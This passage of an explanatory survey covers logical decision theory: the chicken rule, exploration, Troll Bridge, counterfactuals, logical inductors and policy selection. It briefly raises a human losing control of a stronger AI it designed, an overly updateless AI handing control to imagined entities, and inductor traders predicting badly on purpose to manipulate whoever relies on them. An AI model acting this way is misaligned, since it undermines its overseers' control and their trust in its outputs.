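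The agent never has to use the rule, but because it would, it can never prove in advance what it will do. The search that starts with the best outcome has much the same effect without stating the rule, since an agent using it also takes an action if it proves that it won't, unless it finds another way to the best outcome. In *UDT with known search order* (2014), Benson-Tilsen studies agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. He proves that playing chicken is the only way for such agents to guarantee the best behaviour.

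### Adding uncertainty

An agent that weighs probabilities has the same problem in another form. Conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability. If the agent knows it won't take the $10, that probability is 0, so the expected utility of taking the $10 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code can't avoid this, because it can deduce its choice from the code.

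An agent whose hardware might fail is never quite certain of what it will do, so the division is possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an agent that will almost certainly take the worse action and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose it expects to take $5 rather than $10, and would pay $20 for repairs if it found that it had been hit. Given that it takes the $10, it has been hit, so it expects to end up with −$10. It therefore takes the $5, as it predicted. Its probabilities are accurate, but they describe what would have to be true for it to take the $10, and the agent wanted to know what taking the $10 would lead to.

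If the agent faces similar choices many times, epsilon-exploration can force it to try every action by making it take each one at random with a small probability, epsilon. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, in which the agent does something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Exploration works in the five-and-ten problem because the agent sometimes takes the $10, finds that it has $10, and stops believing that it would get some other amount.

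However, exploration reveals what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, and the same action taken on purpose may have different results. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that explores and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and will not hire a thief. A theft that comes from a random impulse doesn't show in the applicant's character, so the guard benefits whenever it steals as exploration. If the guard concludes that stealing is a good policy, the next interviewer will see this and turn it down.

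Newcomb's problem, with the same stakes as before, is a more extreme example. Suppose the predictor knows what the agent usually does but cannot foresee its explorations. An agent that usually takes both boxes finds the box empty whenever it tries taking just one, so it learns that taking one box pays $0 and taking both pays $1,000. An agent that usually takes one box finds the million there when it happens to take both, so it learns that taking both pays $1,001,000. Both agents have accurate records and conclude that they should take two boxes, which leaves them with $1,000 each time.

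Exploration also leads an agent to try its most disastrous options sooner or later. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that such an agent would eventually press a button that destroys the world, and prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk.

### Troll Bridge

Acting against one's own predictions, whether by the chicken rule or by exploration, makes the kind of proof it was meant to exclude possible in a new way. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat found an example, which he stated in a few lines of code in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He was objecting to a proposal for inferring counterfactuals from the lengths of proofs. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents the example as a story.

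An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll lives under the bridge and will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and wading through the stream 0. In the purely logical version, the agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and if it is, the bridge is safe.

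Suppose the agent crosses if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10, and otherwise wades. Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic.

1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing yields 10. Together with the proof of P, this proves that the agent doesn't cross, since it can't get both 10 and −10.
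3. But one can check, step by step, the proof that made the agent cross, and so prove that it does cross.
4. Peano arithmetic therefore proves a contradiction, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true, and by Löb's theorem P is provable.

The agent has now proved that it would be blown up if it crossed the bridge, so it wades instead. It never crosses the bridge, even though its axioms are sound.

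An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and Demski doesn't object to its wading. But he is troubled by its certainty that the bridge would have exploded. It should be unsure, yet it reasons as though stepping on to the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. As the reader paraphrased it, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the agent had better not cross. Demski accepts the paraphrase but doubts that this is a good way to evaluate options. A chess player considering an unusual move should work out how the game would go. If the player reasons "I would only play that if I had gone mad, and then I would play the rest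 of the game badly", the move looks bad only because the player has already decided not to make it.

Another objection is that the argument depends on the details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no proof. Demski replies that one can alter the troll to punish whatever counts as a dumb reason for that agent. In some of these variants, the agent no longer seems to be controlling arithmetic, but it still rejects an action because taking it would be a sign that the agent is insane.

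A probabilistic agent does worse, because its failure can't be explained by the lack of a proof. Suppose it is certain of every theorem and takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. This exception is the chicken rule again, which keeps the expected utilities defined. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the exception. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing has a lower expected utility than wading, so the agent would cross only because of the exception, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Crossing therefore does yield −10 if the agent can prove that it does, and by Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it.

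The size of the risk makes no difference. If being blown up reduced the agent's utility by only a millionth of a unit, and the agent thought its logic had a one-in-a-million chance of being inconsistent, crossing should be worth almost 10. The agent still refuses to cross, because it has proved that it would be blown up if it did.

An agent that reasons logically can stop crossing even after many safe crossings. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that when the troll punishes crossings that come from exploration, a logical inductor with exploration could cross safely for a long time, collecting its 10 each time, and then find the argument against crossing and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards and never looks for proofs can get across if it starts out optimistic enough to cross on purpose.

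The argument may not apply to every bounded reasoner. Readers have objected that Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, whereas a real agent can find only finitely many proofs. Versions of the theorem exist for proofs of bounded length, so anyone making this objection has to show where the bounded argument fails. Another reader asked what would happen in a logical inductor if a trader with 90% of the initial money traded in favor of crossing. Demski answered that if prices jump to certainty when a proof arrives, this trader would be ruined as soon as the deductive process proved that crossing was bad. He conceded that the argument might fail for an inductor whose prices only approach certainty quickly.

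Demski calls the result a catch-22. The chicken rule keeps the agent from falling for spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which are far more common than trolls, but it also leaves the agent unable to cross the bridge. One may decide that Troll Bridge is too hard and accept that agents will fail it. Otherwise, the agent needs a way to evaluate its actions other than adding "I do this" to what it knows and drawing conclusions.

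### Changing one node in a graph

Soares and Fallenstein consider one such way, modelled on Judea Pearl's treatment of causes. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To find out what an action would cause, one cuts the arrows leading into the action's node, sets its value directly, and lets the change spread forwards. Because nothing spreads backwards, the agent draws no conclusion about what must have caused its action. An agent that evaluated crossing this way could hold the consistency of arithmetic fixed and expect to cross safely.

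For UDT, the graph also needs nodes for algorithms. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, one node represents the algorithm that both twins run, with an arrow to each twin's act. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate, so the agent correctly compares the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection.

There is no rule for drawing the graph. The agent would have to pick out algorithms in a physical world of transistors or neurons and recognise when two of them are the same, even if one has been disguised or written in another programming language. The problem is harder when the algorithms are not exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating against it is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the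 agent should cooperate. If the opponent matched the agent only 70% of the time, the values would be 1.4 and 1.6, and the agent should defect. The decision therefore depends on how strongly the graph links the two algorithms, and there is no method for determining that strength.

It is also unclear how a change at one node should spread to others. A change to the agent's algorithm will obviously affect any algorithm that calls it. But an opponent that uses a rough model of the agent, and never refers to the agent's code, may still produce output that depends on what the agent is like. Tracing that dependence requires knowing how changing one mathematical fact would change another, which is what the graph was supposed to show.

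In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes to do without a method for constructing counterfactuals. He compares them to probabilities. Probability theory made progress by specifying which combinations of beliefs are coherent without first settling which beliefs are correct, and counterfactual beliefs might be treated the same way. He argues that one can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, so the two should agree. But the agent need not calculate the first from the second, and this blocks the Troll Bridge argument. Suppose again that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. Its conditional expectation drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation may stay at 10, in which case the agent crosses because crossing looks good, and the troll leaves it alone. The proof that crossing yields −10 therefore fails,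 and the two expectations agree at 10.

Demski has not constructed such an agent, and he describes a problem with learning. In a small Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1 and the other holds $10 if the agent takes only that box. An agent that takes only the second box receives $10, but if it thinks in terms of physical causes, it concludes that it would have received $11 by taking both. It never learns that this is wrong, because nobody pays out on bets about the action it didn't take. He suggests bets that are refunded when their condition turns out false, which would favour beliefs that are accurate about whatever the agent actually does. Ordinary conditional bets in a logical inductor won't work, because they respond to proofs in the way that causes the problem at the bridge.

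### Whether any counterfactual is the correct one

It seems easy to see from outside what an agent should do in any of these problems, and Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* explains why. Whoever invents a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare how they fare, so the inventor sees the result as a function of the choice. The agent inside the problem has no such function, because for it there is only one agent and one action. Demski suspected that new theories of counterfactuals achieve little, because a theorist can use the word "counterfactual" to mean whatever the agent ought to be thinking.

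Demski proposed that the agent recover something like the outside view by going back to an earlier stage of its own reasoning, before it had worked out what it would do. At that stage all its actions still have some probability, so ordinary conditioning is defined. How the result depends on the choice then varies with how much the agent has calculated. In Agent Simulates Predictor, taking only the closed box looks far better than taking both until the agent works out the prediction, and worse afterwards. In his view, there is a series of accounts of what would have happened, one for each level of computing power, rather than a single correct one. Some of them have more of the properties that people want from a counterfactual than others.

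Alison Fernandes makes a similar proposal about ordinary events in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (2024). Fernandes evaluates "if A had happened, B would have" by going back to a time when A still had a reasonable probability and asking how probable B was, given A. The laws that govern the system determine how far back to go. Nothing comparable determines this in Demski's proposal, because a program's output never had a chance of being different. Only the reasoner's knowledge of the output changes, and the reasoner could have done its calculations in a different order.

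One reader of Demski's post argued that no general rule could pick the right stage, because an agent that goes back too far relies on beliefs formed with too little information, and one that doesn't go back far enough has already learned too much. To know where to stop, the agent must already know which facts it would rather not have taken into account. Going back also doesn't help at Troll Bridge. According to Demski's sketch of the argument, an agent whose early stage gets more computing time as the problems continue will eventually find the fatal proof at that stage too.

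*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises a different doubt. Agents may invent their counterfactuals, but that doesn't explain how they choose well. A person about to take the $10 may have an odd idea of what taking the $5 would be like ("I'd have to be blind"), but this does no harm because the $5 is the worse option. A formal agent can have an equally odd idea of the better option and never discover its mistake. People rarely make this mistake, and nobody has yet explained what they do differently.

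According to *$1000 USD prize—Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already thinks in counterfactuals. If so, it may be impossible to build them from something simpler, such as proofs or probabilities. Demski can answer that an agent at an early stage needs only probabilities, since its options are still open. But to recommend one stage over another, he has to compare how agents would fare reasoning from each, and that comparison already uses counterfactuals.

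## Using a reasoner's earliest beliefs as its prior

If an agent chooses from the standpoint of an earlier stage of its reasoning, the simplest stage to use is the first one. The agent records the probabilities it had before it did any mathematics and treats the results of its calculations as observations. It adopts the policy with the highest expected utility under the recorded probabilities. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a milder version, in which an agent that becomes updateless partway through its life keeps the logical probabilities it had at that moment.

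The most direct way to extend UDT to logic is to use a reasoner's earliest beliefs as its prior. An agent whose earliest beliefs assign probability 1/2 to a distant digit being even will pay in the counterlogical mugging. Because it always uses the same probabilities, its earlier selves have no reason to bind its later ones. But the approach works only if the agent can also work out which policy is best and its first probabilities are worth following.

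### Handing control to a stronger self

In the usual models of UDT, the agent knows all of logic at the outset and learns only by observation. Garrabrant points out that such an agent is as capable at the beginning as it will ever be. It can choose a complete policy at once for its later selves to follow blindly, so one could even say that the only agent is the one at the beginning of time.

An agent that learns mathematics is weakest at the beginning, when it can't hold a policy that covers every way its later calculations might turn out. It therefore has to choose a program for its later self to run. For example, an agent might be able to add but know little else, and one day have to bet on whether large numbers are prime. It completely understands the policy "Pay if the coin lands heads." It can just as easily write down "Run this test for primes and bet on the result," but whether the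 test works is a mathematical question it has not yet studied. Garrabrant concludes that it is hard to be updateless about logic because the agent has to defer to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand, whereas it is easy to be updateless about observations because the agent defers to a simple policy that it understands.

Garrabrant classes this as a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent directs a stronger one to act on its behalf. In most applications he has in mind, the limited agent is a human and the stronger one is an AI. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, but it may not stay in control. A reflectively stable agent's past and future selves never want different things, and Garrabrant thinks this requires a single center of control that lasts the agent's whole life. The center has to be simple enough for the agent to follow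 in its first moments, and the agent must still follow it after becoming far more capable.

By then the agent may see little reason to keep the commitments its earlier versions made. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Desiderata for decision theory* that those versions "had worse opinions about what policies are good", so it is unclear when a later version should carry out their commitments. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* traces the conflict to a change in what the agent cares about. Before it calculates a digit, the agent will give up money in worlds where the digit is even to gain more in worlds where it is odd. If the digit turns out to be even, the odd worlds no longer count, so the agent trades outcomes off differently, much as if its utility function had changed. It could avoid this by never changing how it weighs the worlds, but it has to learn mathematics somehow. A commenter on the post wondered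 whether this means that maximising expected utility is a mistake.

Garrabrant also observes that any agent that gains computing power and can rewrite itself already fits his description, since its early self picks the program that its later self runs. He finds this unsatisfying because we may understand the chosen program much less well than the agent that chose it. A reader replied that anyone who trusts the early agent's decisions should also trust its choice of program, and that anyone who doesn't trust them has a problem regardless. That seems fair, but it makes our trust in the program depend on the early agent's judgment.

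### Arbitrary beliefs and permanent commitments

If the early agent is a logical inductor, its judgment may be terrible, because its early prices can be almost anything. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski notes that logical induction, although the best available theory of logical uncertainty, gives "essentially no guarantees" about beliefs formed in a short time.

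In an invented example, an agent that keeps its first beliefs earns $10 each time it correctly names the parity of a distant digit of pi. Before each answer, it has time to run a program that calculates the digit. The program is always right, so an agent that bases its answers on the output wins every time.

On day 1, the agent's inductor has not learned how the program's output is related to the digit. Its prices assign probability 1/2 to each parity and probability r to the program being right about any digit, whichever parity it reports. Under these prices, no record of past successes would change r. Repeating the program's output is therefore worth 10r dollars per digit, contradicting it is worth 10(1 − r) dollars, and always giving the same answer is worth 5 dollars.

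| r on day 1 | Policy that looks best on day 1 | Expected winnings per digit on day 1 | Actual winnings per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Repeat the program's output | $9.00 | $10 |
| 0.51 | Repeat the program's output | $5.10 | $10 |
| 0.49 | Contradict it | $5.10 | $0 |
| 0.20 | Contradict it | $8.00 | $0 |

All four sets of prices could belong to logical inductors that agree from day 2 on. An updateful agent using any of them would eventually learn to trust the program. An updateless agent that starts at 0.49 contradicts the program forever, even after proving the program correct.

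The agent would do much better if its starting beliefs left room for learning. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance that the program is right only one time in five and a 10% chance that the program is always right, and it sees whether each answer wins. The best policy under these beliefs is to contradict the program for the first two digits and, if the program is right both times, to repeat its output from then on unless it later makes a mistake. If the program is always right, the agent misses out on $20 and then wins every time, without abandoning its prior. Demski's ideal is early beliefs like these, which reflect all the possibilities in later updates, so that the policy they favor reacts properly to later calculations. He argues that early beliefs should at least correctly represent how poor they are. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't ensure this on day 1.

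Using even earlier beliefs makes the problem worse. To pay in a counterlogical mugging about an easy fact, an agent has to use beliefs from before it knew that fact, and Demski accepts in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that this means taking "crazier possibilities" seriously. One reader of the post worried that an overly updateless AI could hand control to entities we don't think exist.

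The early mistakes may not be random, because some of the traders in a logical inductor might pursue goals of their own. According to a comment under Benson-Tilsen's post on logical priors, such a trader could predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relied on the prices. The commenter thought this could make the prices untrustworthy even after the inductor had run long enough to learn every logical fact we know.

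### An inductor that sees no theorems

A Bayesian with a bad current belief can still identify its prior. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a problem for an agent that can't. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor does not, and gives each value a probability of 1/2. The agent takes either 5 or 10 units of utility. If the bit is 1, it also receives a bonus of 100p¹⁰⁰⁰, where p is the probability the predictor gives to the agent taking 5 had the bit been 0. The bonus is 100 if p = 1, but only about 0.004 if p = 0.99.

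When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect the agent's payoff, so an agent that learns from its rewards takes the 10. When the bit is 1, it can't control what it would have done at 0, so it takes the 10 again. It averages 10, whereas a policy of taking 5 at 0 and 10 at 1 averages 57.5 if the predictor is certain of it. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone who refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide reveals this by refusing, so they may want to refuse at other times too, even if doing so has some social downside.

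An updateless Bayesian would use its prior about the bit to choose the better policy. But a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from conditioning a starting distribution, so it has no prior of this kind to go back to.

Garrabrant had hoped to use a universal inductor as the prior. This is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems. *Universal Inductors* defines it as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, whose probabilities meet the logical induction criterion when the deductive process proves nothing. To apply it to arithmetic, one can number the sentences and let each bit record whether the corresponding sentence is true. Each string then labels every sentence of arithmetic true or false, and most strings label some sentences incorrectly.

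An ordinary logical inductor's early prices can break the rules of probability, but a universal inductor gives a proper distribution every day, so its conditional probabilities always make sense. Conditioning each day's distribution on the theorems of Peano arithmetic proved so far gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. Conditioning the same distributions on theorems of set theory gives one for set theory, which is why they are called universal. In the limit, every finite string of bits keeps some probability, so the inductor never rules out a theory because of its first few verdicts.

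This seemed to offer an updateless agent a way to separate the beliefs it started with from what it had learned. Garrabrant considered an agent with two parts. The first proves theorems, and the second chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each collection of theorems the first part might prove. To evaluate a policy, the second part averages the utility of the strings in which the agent chooses that policy, using the universal inductor's probabilities without conditioning on any theorems. It then picks the policy with the highest average and applies it to the theorems the first part has proved.

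A universal inductor has the wrong kind of uncertainty. It is uncertain about which theory describes its string, but it can still know what a computation outputs. A powerful inductor's probabilities already reflect pi's later digits, because a string that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it usually takes much longer to describe than one that keeps following it, and so gets much less probability. In the mugging with an even digit, the agent is therefore nearly certain that the digit is even before it considers any theorem. It values the policy of paying at about −$10, so it refuses.

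Benson-Tilsen gives an example of how an inductor can learn a logical fact without conditioning on it. A universal inductor is conditioned on enough arithmetic to define pi, then asked for the probability that binary digit number 10¹⁰⁰ is 1. On day 10, it can do no better than about 1/2. On day 10¹⁰⁰, its answer is close to 0 or 1, although it has conditioned on the same statements. Some of the traders have calculated the digit in the meantime, and the market's prices reflect the result without any record of the change, so nobody can ask the inductor what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

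Returning to the distribution for day 10, which doesn't contain the digit, would mean using a prior as arbitrary as any other early beliefs. Even in the long run, it is unclear how much the choice of universal inductor matters. *Universal Inductors* leaves open whether the probabilities that any two universal inductors give to finite strings in the limit always stay within some fixed factor of each other.

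Garrabrant came to see uncertainty about which theory is true as mostly a distraction from uncertainty about computations. A reader defended the earlier work as a useful analogy, because asking what an imaginary device for solving the halting problem would output is somewhat like asking what a very long calculation will output, and the question about the device was easier to study.

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tries another way of building an agent on a universal inductor. Each trader receives a possible action and bets on what the world would be like if the agent took it. The agent compares actions using these predictions, and traders gain or lose money according to their predictions about the action it takes. Benson-Tilsen expects the design to suffer from spurious counterfactuals, because the agent never tests predictions about actions it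 doesn't take.

Garrabrant describes how a bad starting point could harm an agent in the five-and-ten problem. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly on the value of the $5 but also bets that taking the $10 would yield almost nothing, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $10 are then void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. An arbitrary starting point can therefore fix an agent's behavior forever, even if the agent always uses its latest beliefs.

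### What Omega would have to change

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) draws a more general conclusion by testing a universal inductor on the counterlogical mugging. If the agent uses the limiting distribution, conditioned on a long initial stretch of pi, it is nearly certain of the digit that Omega will ask about. It then in effect follows the rule of paying only if it calculates that the digit is one for which Omega gives the reward.

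That rule fails if Omega also changes the simulated agent's calculation, but a universal inductor is surprisingly hard to fool in this way. Its traders include programs that calculate pi by well-known methods and by methods that nobody has invented yet. Some calculate it in encrypted form, and others check their work and report an error if anyone has altered a single bit. Omega would have to change all these calculations consistently, along with any other mathematics they depend on. The post compares this to asking what an algorithm based on a certain way of factoring matrices would do if no such factoring existed.

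Omega could instead alter only the calculations of pi that it recognises. The post regards this as tampering with the agent's prior, and argues that no policy can be expected to work well with whatever beliefs somebody else inserts. For example, a predictor might base its decisions on what you would do if you were convinced the moon was about to hit the earth. You probably couldn't control what that version of you did. An agent that knew Omega's method could still rewrite itself to pay whenever it noticed signs of this tampering, but that would work only if Omega simulated the agent after the change.

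The author concludes that updatelessness is hard even to define for a universal inductor, because it depends on mathematical truths that nobody can cleanly separate out. The argument is weaker for a reasoner that keeps all its knowledge of pi in one routine, since Omega could change that routine without changing anything else. It also doesn't answer Slepnev's argument about the program that has to write its successor before it can calculate the digit.

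Another suggestion, from an online discussion about updatelessness, is that the trouble begins with logic itself. Peano arithmetic proves sentences, and proving a sentence is a way of learning that it is true, so in that sense the theory already updates. Building updateless reasoning on it might then be as futile as building it on probabilities that have already changed in response to evidence. Its proposer described the thought as very vague and had no idea what an updateless replacement for ordinary logic would look like.

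### What a successful account would need

Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a thin logical prior, meaning beliefs about mathematics that an agent could compute early and that would still be rich enough for it to choose policies well. The list below combines Benson-Tilsen's requirements, Demski's demand about the quality of early beliefs, and a requirement from *Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*.

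- Thinking for longer should not by itself change the beliefs that the agent uses to judge policies. A weaker version allows small changes, as long as they give the agent no wish to bind its later self.
- Those beliefs must give sensible estimates of what would follow from each policy, including policies that the agent won't adopt.
- The agent must be able to make use of whatever it calculates later, however much computing power it gains.
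- The beliefs must be good enough at the start to represent how unreliable they are.
- The agent must be able to consult them about questions that it had not considered when it formed them.
- People studying the agent must be able to use the beliefs to say something specific about how it will behave later.

The last requirement rules out what Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent forms once and uses to decide what to calculate next. An agent with a small prior is trivially stable, because it does whatever looked best at one moment. We can say nothing more about the agent unless the prior is good enough to learn from later calculations and its designers understand it well.

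A thin prior can have some mathematics built in, so the agent need not start from complete ignorance. The agent will then refuse to pay in muggings about those facts, but this does no harm, because instability comes only from facts it learns later. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that choosing a good prior may depend partly on human judgment, and so may not have a purely mathematical solution. A reader agreed, but thought it should be possible to find a prior that was at least "not actively bad".

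Letting the agent consult its early beliefs conflicts with keeping them fixed. The agent has to think to answer a new question, and if it thinks for long enough, it will calculate the fact it is supposed not to know. *Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes limiting thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. A question about the trillionth digit of pi might get 12 units of thinking time and one about the quadrillionth 15, far too little to calculate either digit. An agent asked to pay because 206,892,346 is even could see at once that the number is even, and would keep its money. However, the limit depends on how Omega states the question. If Omega spent months saying "one plus one plus one" to name the position of a digit, the agent would have time to calculate the digit and would refuse to pay.

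Ordinary logical inductors can't be consulted in this way, because a trader's bet on one sentence may depend on the price of any other. To find one price from an early day, one has to work out that day's whole market, which covers only a limited number of sentences. The same post therefore groups sentences by length. A trader betting on a sentence may look only at prices from the same group or groups of shorter sentences, on the same day or earlier. It carries its unspent money to the next group of longer sentences or leaves some for the next day. Any single price then depends on finitely many others, and one can calculate it long afterwards without letting any trader exceed its budget. This gives an early inductor beliefs about sentences of any length, but doesn't make those beliefs good. The author also tried to adjust such an inductor so that a version of UDT using it would behave sensibly,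 but got lost in technical details.

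## Letting early beliefs choose a policy for later ones

Nobody has found early beliefs good enough to set an agent's policy for its whole life, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a compromise that relies less on them. For each problem, the agent uses beliefs from an early stage of its reasoning to choose how it will use the beliefs it reaches later. As the agent meets more problems, this early stage comes later in its reasoning, so the beliefs it uses to choose improve. Demski calls the method a dirty trick that provides little insight, but he knew of no other trick that handled so many problems at once.

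### Two stages of one inductor

Suppose an agent faces a numbered series of decision problems and can run a logical inductor to stage n on problem n. The straightforward approach takes the action with the highest expected utility under the stage n prices. An agent that does this is updateful about mathematics, so it refuses to pay in counterlogical mugging and takes both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. Policy selection divides the decision into four steps.

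1. The agent runs the inductor to an early stage, f(n), which is much smaller than n. Demski suggests the logarithm of n.
2. It takes a finite list of policies. Each one is a program that reads the stage n prices and returns an action.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate the expected utility of adopting each program, and selects the program with the highest estimate. Occasionally it selects one at random instead.
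4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, lets the selected program read the prices, and takes the action the program returns.

If m stands for f(n), the estimate for a program p in the third step is

E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy on problem x is p),

where E_m is an average under the stage m prices and U(x) is the utility the agent gets from problem x. The formula refers to an unspecified problem x because the number n may be too long to appear in any sentence that has a price by stage m. For example, if f(n) were twice the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded to the nearest whole number, stage 20 would have to serve every problem from 862 to 1,217. It picks one program for all of them. Demski thinks this should do little harm, since the program can look up the actual number when it runs.

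A program on the list might take the action that looks best under the late prices, or take one box whatever those prices are. Another could in principle ignore the inductor and run some other reasoner. Demski expects the useful programs to be short and to rely on the late prices instead of doing most of the reasoning themselves.

### A digit at stage 20

This invented example has an early stage of 20 and a late stage of 1,000. Omega offers the usual counterlogical mugging, asking for $10 if a digit of pi is even and paying $100 if it is odd. For simplicity, every problem that stage 20 serves concerns the same digit. The table gives the value of two policies under the stage 20 prices, first for a digit that the inductor takes 200 stages to work out, then for one that takes 10 stages and turns out to be even.

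| Policy | Digit takes 200 stages | Digit takes 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $45 | −$10 |
| Do what looks best under the stage 1,000 prices | $0 | $0 |

At stage 20 the agent does not yet know the harder digit, so it selects a program that pays. By stage 1,000 it knows that this digit is even, but the program still pays. The agent already knows the easier digit at stage 20, so for that digit it selects a program that refuses to pay.

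The agent keeps thinking after stage 20. Suppose someone offers it $10 for naming the parity of the harder digit. Under the early prices, any fixed answer is worth $5, while the policy "give the answer that the late prices favor" is worth nearly $10 if by stage 20 the agent has learned to trust its beliefs at stage 1,000. The agent therefore uses its later knowledge of the digit in the bet but ignores it in the mugging. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* called this the main attraction of spending a small fixed time choosing a successor program and then running it.

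### Why the list must grow slowly

The list of programs has to keep growing, or it might never include the best one. But when an agent picks the program with the highest of many poor estimates, that estimate will usually be too high. Suppose the list holds 1,000 unfamiliar programs, each worth $5, and the estimates of their value scatter around $5 with a standard deviation of $1. The highest estimate will typically be a little over $8, so the agent will pass over a familiar program that it correctly values at $7. With only ten unfamiliar programs, the highest estimate will typically be about $6.50, and the agent will usually choose the familiar program.

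A logical inductor can correct this kind of error if the list is short enough. If the winning programs keep doing worse than estimated, a trader can bet against them. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't bet against only the program with the highest estimate. It can, however, bet that every program whose estimate is within a small margin of the top is overestimated. If the typical overestimate is larger than the margin, the trader makes money, and its bets push the estimates down. The trader has to check the whole list in the time available at the early stage, which limits how fast the list can grow. Demski thinks it quite likely that some rate of growth works, but he did not calculate one.

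### Experiments that others can foresee

The agent also needs evidence about programs it would not otherwise select, so it sometimes selects one at random. Ordinary exploration shows only what happens when an agent acts unpredictably, so an agent can't learn from it to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Demski arrived at the two-stage design in *Predictable Exploration* while trying to fix this. An agent would learn more if others could predict its experiments, but if the agent can predict them too, it gives the actions it won't take a probability near 0, and its estimates for those actions may be worthless. With two stages, only the early stage has to be unable to predict the experiments. The agent can explore when a sentence about the early market's own prices is true, much like the earlier example that was true only if it cost less than 50 cents. If the threshold is one cent, stage f(n)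 can do no better than to give exploration a probability of about 1%. A predictor who runs the inductor further can see whether the agent will explore and which program it will try. When the program is "take one box", the predictor fills the box, and the agent learns what happens when it predictably takes one box.

The experiments test whole policies because testing a predictable action can mislead an agent in games. An agent that announces "I will cooperate this time" in a prisoner's dilemma gives the other player a reason to defect, and so learns that cooperating is a mistake. It would learn something different by trying a policy that responds to what the other player is likely to do. The early market can't evaluate every function from prices to actions, but *Predictable Exploration* suggests that policies depending on a few important beliefs may be enough.

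### What the method achieves

None of the results for policy selection has a full proof. Demski argues from what logical inductors are known to learn in the limit, and he leaves details such as how the list grows unsettled. His claims describe the policy an agent will converge to, and convergence may take a very long time because the early stage advances so slowly.

In the five-and-ten problem, exploration eventually gives the agent correct beliefs about both bills, so it takes the $10. In counterlogical mugging, it converges to paying as long as the digits are too hard to work out by stage f(n).

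In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent converges to taking one box if the early stage is early enough. Suppose the predictor can run the inductor to stage 100. It can then repeat the selection at stage 20 and see which program the agent chose. At stage 20 the agent hasn't worked out the prediction, so it still expects the box to be full if it selects "take one box", and empty otherwise. If the predictor could only reach stage 5, the agent would know the prediction before selecting anything and would take both boxes.

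A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent that searches for proofs probably can't do the same. Suppose Omega uses stronger axioms than the agent's and fills the box if it can prove that the agent takes one box. The agent would have to stop searching at a point where it can prove both that Omega can still follow its reasoning and that Omega's proofs won't mislead Omega. The first requires stopping early and the second requires continuing, and the limits that Löb's theorem places on bounded proofs make it very unlikely that any point satisfies both. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger reasoner from that reasoner's record, so it probably does have a suitable stopping point.

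Demski also considers an agent whose creator wants flowers planted. The creator reads the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. If existing is worth 100 to the agent and planting reduces that by 10, a policy of planting is worth 90 and a policy of not planting is worth 0, because the creator would never run an agent with that policy. Policy selection correctly chooses planting if the early beliefs leave open whether the agent exists. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor facts about the agent, or sensory data, from the beginning. The early beliefs could then imply that the agent exists, so policy selection would compare 90 for planting with 100 for not planting.

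### XOR blackmail

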